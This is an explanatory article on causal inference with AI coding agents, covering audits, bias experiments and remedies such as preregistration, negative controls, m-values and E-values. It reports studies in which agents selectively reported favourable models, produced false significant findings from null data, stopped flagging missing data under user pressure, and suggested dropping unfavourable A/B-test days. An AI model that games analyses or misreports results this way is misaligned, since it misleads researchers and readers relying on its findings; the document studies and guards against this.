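| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation switches certain genes on | Correlation 0.70, 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
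| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Hazard ratio 2.46, 248 patients | 1.7% for ranking patients, 37% for size of effect | Ambiguous |

Nusrat and Nusrat count OGT and CDO1 as one claim with a mixed result. "Refuted" is too strong for the first claim, because four cell lines are too few to test it. The mistake was to present any finding from so little data. Even if the two scores had ranked all four lines in exactly the same or the reverse order, chance alone would produce one of those two outcomes one time in 12.

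The success with CDO1 also needs some caution. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and 0.39% of them is 78, so if Kosmos chose CDO1 after scanning the whole genome, we would expect it to find a gene that correlated this strongly. Comparing one gene with random genes does not correct for such a search. As Nusrat and Nusrat point out, the audit is also limited because it used the same data as Kosmos.

Kosmos had also proposed that CDO1 was an upstream regulator. This is a causal claim, but the audit tested only whether CDO1 was a good predictor. The genes that radiation switched on were typical of one subtype of breast cancer, so subtype could be a confounder that affects both CDO1 and the response to radiation. Blocking CDO1 in some cells and then irradiating them would test the causal claim directly.

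### Opposite beliefs, opposite findings

Random genes are a good comparison when an agent picks one gene from thousands. Most causal questions involve different choices, such as which people to include, how to measure the cause, and what to adjust for. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) studied whether an agent's stated beliefs influence these choices.

The study used four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for government welfare, how coffee affects health, how teenagers' social media use affects their mental health, and how the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. The agents, all copies of Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously, but not to reach any particular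 result.

1. Each agent fitted ten statistical models and recorded the results.
2. It reviewed them, explained what it would change, and fitted ten more, continuing for ten rounds.
3. It chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.
4. A second agent corrected errors in the statistical method, and a reviewer running on a different company's model passed or failed the analysis.

On immigration, Miao and colleagues compared the agents with 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey. Teams opposed to immigration tended to find that it reduces support for welfare, and teams in favour tended to find the opposite. For each one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap before rounding. The gap in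 statistical significance, measured by z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error), was 5.7 among the agents and 0.6 among the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.8 points, so their choices alone could produce a disagreement. The gap on the real data was larger, perhaps because the agents had more to select from when the data contained real patterns.

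In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. Their notes show how. Two agents looked at essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The agent opposed to immigration recorded it as "immigration → less welfare support". The agent in favour wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for differences between countries.

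The second agent's objection was reasonable. Countries with more immigrants differ in many other ways, and a careful analyst would worry about that whatever the result. But the agent showed bias by raising the problem only when the result was unwelcome. Adjusting for stable differences between countries did not favour the agent's side either, since models that did so were, on average, more likely to give a negative estimate.

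The choice of immigration measure had a bigger influence. Models that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used recent migration tended to give positive ones. Agents in favour of immigration had about twice the odds of using recent migration. Both measures are defensible, so this kind of bias is hard to see in a finished report.

The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and the results above include only those. Miao and colleagues also had people with doctoral-level training in statistics review 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%), though the reviewers often disagreed with one another. They judged whether each analysis was defensible, but they could not tell from a summary of one analysis whether its author had chosen it over 99 others. Each agent's work took about 15 minutes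 and cost $1.68, so anyone can now cheaply get a respectable-looking analysis that supports what they believe.

### Biased estimates or biased conclusions?

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question and got a different result. They ran Claude Code (on Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (on GPT-5.5) 20 times each. When they told the agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimates barely moved. Claude Code concluded in favour of this hypothesis in five runs, up from two, and Codex did so in four, up from three, which could easily be chance.

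They also tried instructing the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

| Agent | Instruction | Estimates that were significantly negative | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select matching results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Select matching results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

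Claude Code's estimates changed only a little, but its conclusions nearly reversed. A reader would have needed to compare the two to see that the conclusions changed because of the instruction and not because of the evidence.

Several design differences could explain why a stated belief mattered in one experiment and not in the other. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, reminded them of their perspective in every round, and looked at the one result each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues compared agents given a belief with agents given none, and averaged over all the models each agent ran, which would hide much of any bias in the final choice. The language models differed too. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so how much a belief matters in ordinary use remains uncertain.

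An agent may report a false effect even without a belief about the answer. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A single analysis chosen in advance would be statistically significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%. An analyst who honestly ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to reach 54% (1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54) and about 41 to reach 88%.

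Pressure from a user can also make an agent less likely to report that it cannot answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes tasks in which the data or code was missing and the correct response was to point this out. Claude Code did so every time under a neutral prompt and 70% of the time under one that nudged it towards confirming the published result. Codex's rate fell from 90% to 60%. On the full set of tasks, which were mostly reproducible, neither agent became less accurate.

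Similar problems have appeared in commercial use. Meta built an agent to help its staff analyse A/B tests, which are experiments that randomly assign users to different versions of a product. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent suggested removing readings from unfavourable days in a number of sessions, but does not say how often this happened. Some users had invited this, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period was statistically significant. Random assignment protected these experiments from confounders, but dropping unfavourable days can still make chance variation look like an effect.

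### Formulaic papers from public health data

Public health datasets offer the same opportunity to anyone with an internet connection. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) contains hundreds of variables on thousands of people. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* explains how a group could tabulate these variables and search for significant correlations without a hypothesis. Testing 100 possible causes against 50 diseases involves 5,000 pairs. If none of the pairs were related, about 250 would still look significant at the usual 5% level, and each could be written up as a paper.

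*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes many NHANES papers that link a single predictor to a disease with many causes. Such papers avoid correcting for the number of possible comparisons. *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) reports that Suchak and colleagues counted about four formulaic papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by 9 October. The publishers PLOS and Frontiers have since said that they will no longer consider studies that rely on NHANES alone.

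The growth extends well beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health and biomedical datasets and found suspicious growth in the number of papers mentioning nine of them. These papers rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. Papers mentioning genomics, the comparison topic, grew by a factor of only 1.4. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using FinnGen, a Finnish project whose genetic results are a convenient source for Mendelian randomisation, the share with "causal" in the title rose from 17.1% to 30.7%.

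The evidence that AI caused this is itself observational. Spick and colleagues cite the faster growth from late 2022 and the formulaic titles. Their method counts papers and words but does not identify which papers a language model helped to write. Paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced articles, existed before language models, and easier access to data could also have contributed. The 11,577 extra papers must include some good ones. AI assistance probably explains part of the growth, but nobody has measured how much.

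Language models that propose causal links will also learn from these papers, so many careless papers claiming the same false link could make it seem well established.

### Scrambled data and negative controls

An analyst can test an agent's whole procedure by running it on data that cannot contain the effect. As in the immigration experiment, the analyst shuffles the supposed cause among the cases and has the agent start again from the beginning. If the agent reports an effect in much more than 5% of these runs, the procedure is producing false findings, whether through selective reporting or a faulty statistical test.

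Scrambling cannot detect confounding, because it also breaks the link between the confounder and the supposed cause. In the invented hormone example, hormone users had less heart disease than other women (3.0% against 4.7%) only because more of them were well off. If an analyst scrambled the record of who took hormones, both groups would have a rate of about 4%. An agent could correctly report no effect in the scrambled data, pass the test, and still wrongly conclude from the real data that hormones prevent heart disease.

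Negative controls are better suited to this problem. The analyst picks an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can, then runs the same analysis on it. Suppose that 1% of the richer women and 3% of the others are hurt in road accidents. Three quarters of hormone users in the example are well off, compared with a third of non-users, so the accident rates are:

hormone users: 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 3% = 1.5%
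other women: 0.33 × 1% + 0.67 × 3% = 2.3%

Hormones would seem to prevent more than a third of road injuries, which is absurd, so the analyst should also doubt the result for heart disease. Researchers have exposed confounding this way in real studies. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported that older Americans vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die even before the flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented flu deaths. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated.

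A negative control can detect only confounders that affect the control outcome. If richer women had as many road accidents as other women, the test would have found nothing wrong. The test is also valid only if the treatment cannot affect the control outcome. An agent should choose the control before seeing the results, because otherwise it could try several and report one that happens to pass.

### A plan fixed in advance

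Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis, the sample, the statistical model and the rule for reaching a conclusion before seeing the data. It prevents an analyst from choosing the most favourable of 100 models without saying so. Meta now checks completed sessions for requests to search through metrics or dates for a significant result. Daley and colleagues recommend basing decisions on criteria fixed before the experiment starts.

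The protection from preregistration depends on the data not yet existing, as Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) stress in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. With a public dataset, someone can have an agent try a hundred analyses and then register the best one. It is safer to register a plan for the next wave of a survey, or for part of the data that another person has kept back.

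Thomas and colleagues adapted the idea for studies in which a language model labels the data, for example by reading food diaries and judging on which of two days people ate less. A researcher could adjust the prompt until the labels gave the desired answer. To prevent this, they propose registering the prompt and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. In two tasks with no true effect, about 73% of the prompts and settings that produced a false effect on one model failed to produce it on the next. In their own preregistered test, six of seven false effects failed to carry over.

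A written rule for reaching a verdict does not help if the agent ignores it or makes it too lenient. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that matched the hypothesis, 12 of the 20 plans contained no explicit rule. They attribute the change in its conclusions mainly to this omission. But 18 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. In one of the 20 runs told to select matching results, the agent saw the estimates first and then settled on a rule that counted how many pointed in the expected direction. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to compare the conclusion with the plan.

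Researchers can follow a registered plan exactly and still draw the wrong causal conclusion. If the researchers in the hormone example had registered a comparison of users and non-users without adjusting for income, they would have reported a false benefit.

### Repeating the analysis

When nobody fixed a plan in advance, researchers can still test whether the results influenced the choice of analysis, because an agent, unlike a person, can be reset and run again. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many random subsets of the data and compare how often it chooses a given analysis when that analysis gives a favourable result with how often it chooses it overall. The ratio of the first rate to the second, λ, is 1 if the results have no influence on the choice.

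By Bayes' theorem, selecting favourable results makes a small p-value more likely than it should be by a factor λ. Multiplying the reported p-value by λ roughly corrects for this. On the immigration data, λ for GPT-6-Luna was 2.42, even though the agent had explicitly tried to restrain its search. A reported p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.07 and no longer be significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to near 5%. The correction needs many extra runs and assumes that the user wrote the prompt without having seen the data and did not steer the agent afterwards.

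Miao and colleagues instead propose comparing a result with those of other reasonable analyses of the same data. Their m-value, short for multiverse value, measures how extreme a claim is among the analyses that someone could have reported. If t is the reported result, then

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or lower) and (share with a result of t or higher)

For the immigration question, researchers collected 4,392 analyses by agents that were for, against or neutral on immigration, keeping only those that passed AI review. This cost about $100. One human team had reported a very strong negative effect, with a z-score of −12.2. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least that negative, so the team's result had an m-value of 0.03. Its p-value was tiny, but the result depended on an unusual set of choices.

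Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if people had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value that low. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, although human teams may also have had good reasons to use methods that agents rarely try. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that no agent had used.

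A low m-value is a reason to ask how the analyst chose the method, but it does not show that the result is wrong, because the unusual analysis may be the only one that adjusts for an important confounder. A high m-value shows only that other analysts would probably have found the same thing. In 1995, most reasonable analyses of hormone users would have found less heart disease, so that claim would have had a high m-value. The p-value correction does not detect confounding either, since a confounded association can be highly significant without any selection.

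### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, deals with confounding directly. It is the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain a result away completely. For a risk ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If treated people have 1.8 times the risk of an outcome, the E-value is 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. So a confounder could explain the result if it were associated with both the treatment and the outcome by risk ratios of 3 each, beyond what the analyst had already adjusted for.

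The formula comes from a limit on how much bias one confounder can create. If its risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome are a and b, it can produce an apparent risk ratio of at most

a × b / (a + b − 1)

With a and b both equal to 3, this is 9 / 5 = 1.8. A confounder with a risk ratio of 2 for one variable would need one of 9 for the other, since 18 / 10 is also 1.8. Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval around 1.8 started at 1.2, a confounder with risk ratios of about 1.7 for both variables would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

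The E-value does not show whether such a confounder exists. In 1991, the Nurses' Health Study estimated a risk ratio of about 0.56 for hormones and heart disease. For a protective effect, analysts first take the inverse, here 1.8, which gives an E-value of about 3.0. Several weaker confounders could act together, even though few single habits differ that much between women who take hormones and women who do not. The E-value might therefore have looked too reassuring at the time. It also does not cover other problems, such as measurement errors or the way people entered the study.

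An agent could calculate all of these figures in a few minutes, and it would be sensible to require them in any report that makes a causal claim from existing data. None of them replaces an intervention where one is possible. In the hormone case, it took a randomised trial to show that hormones did not give the general protection people expected.
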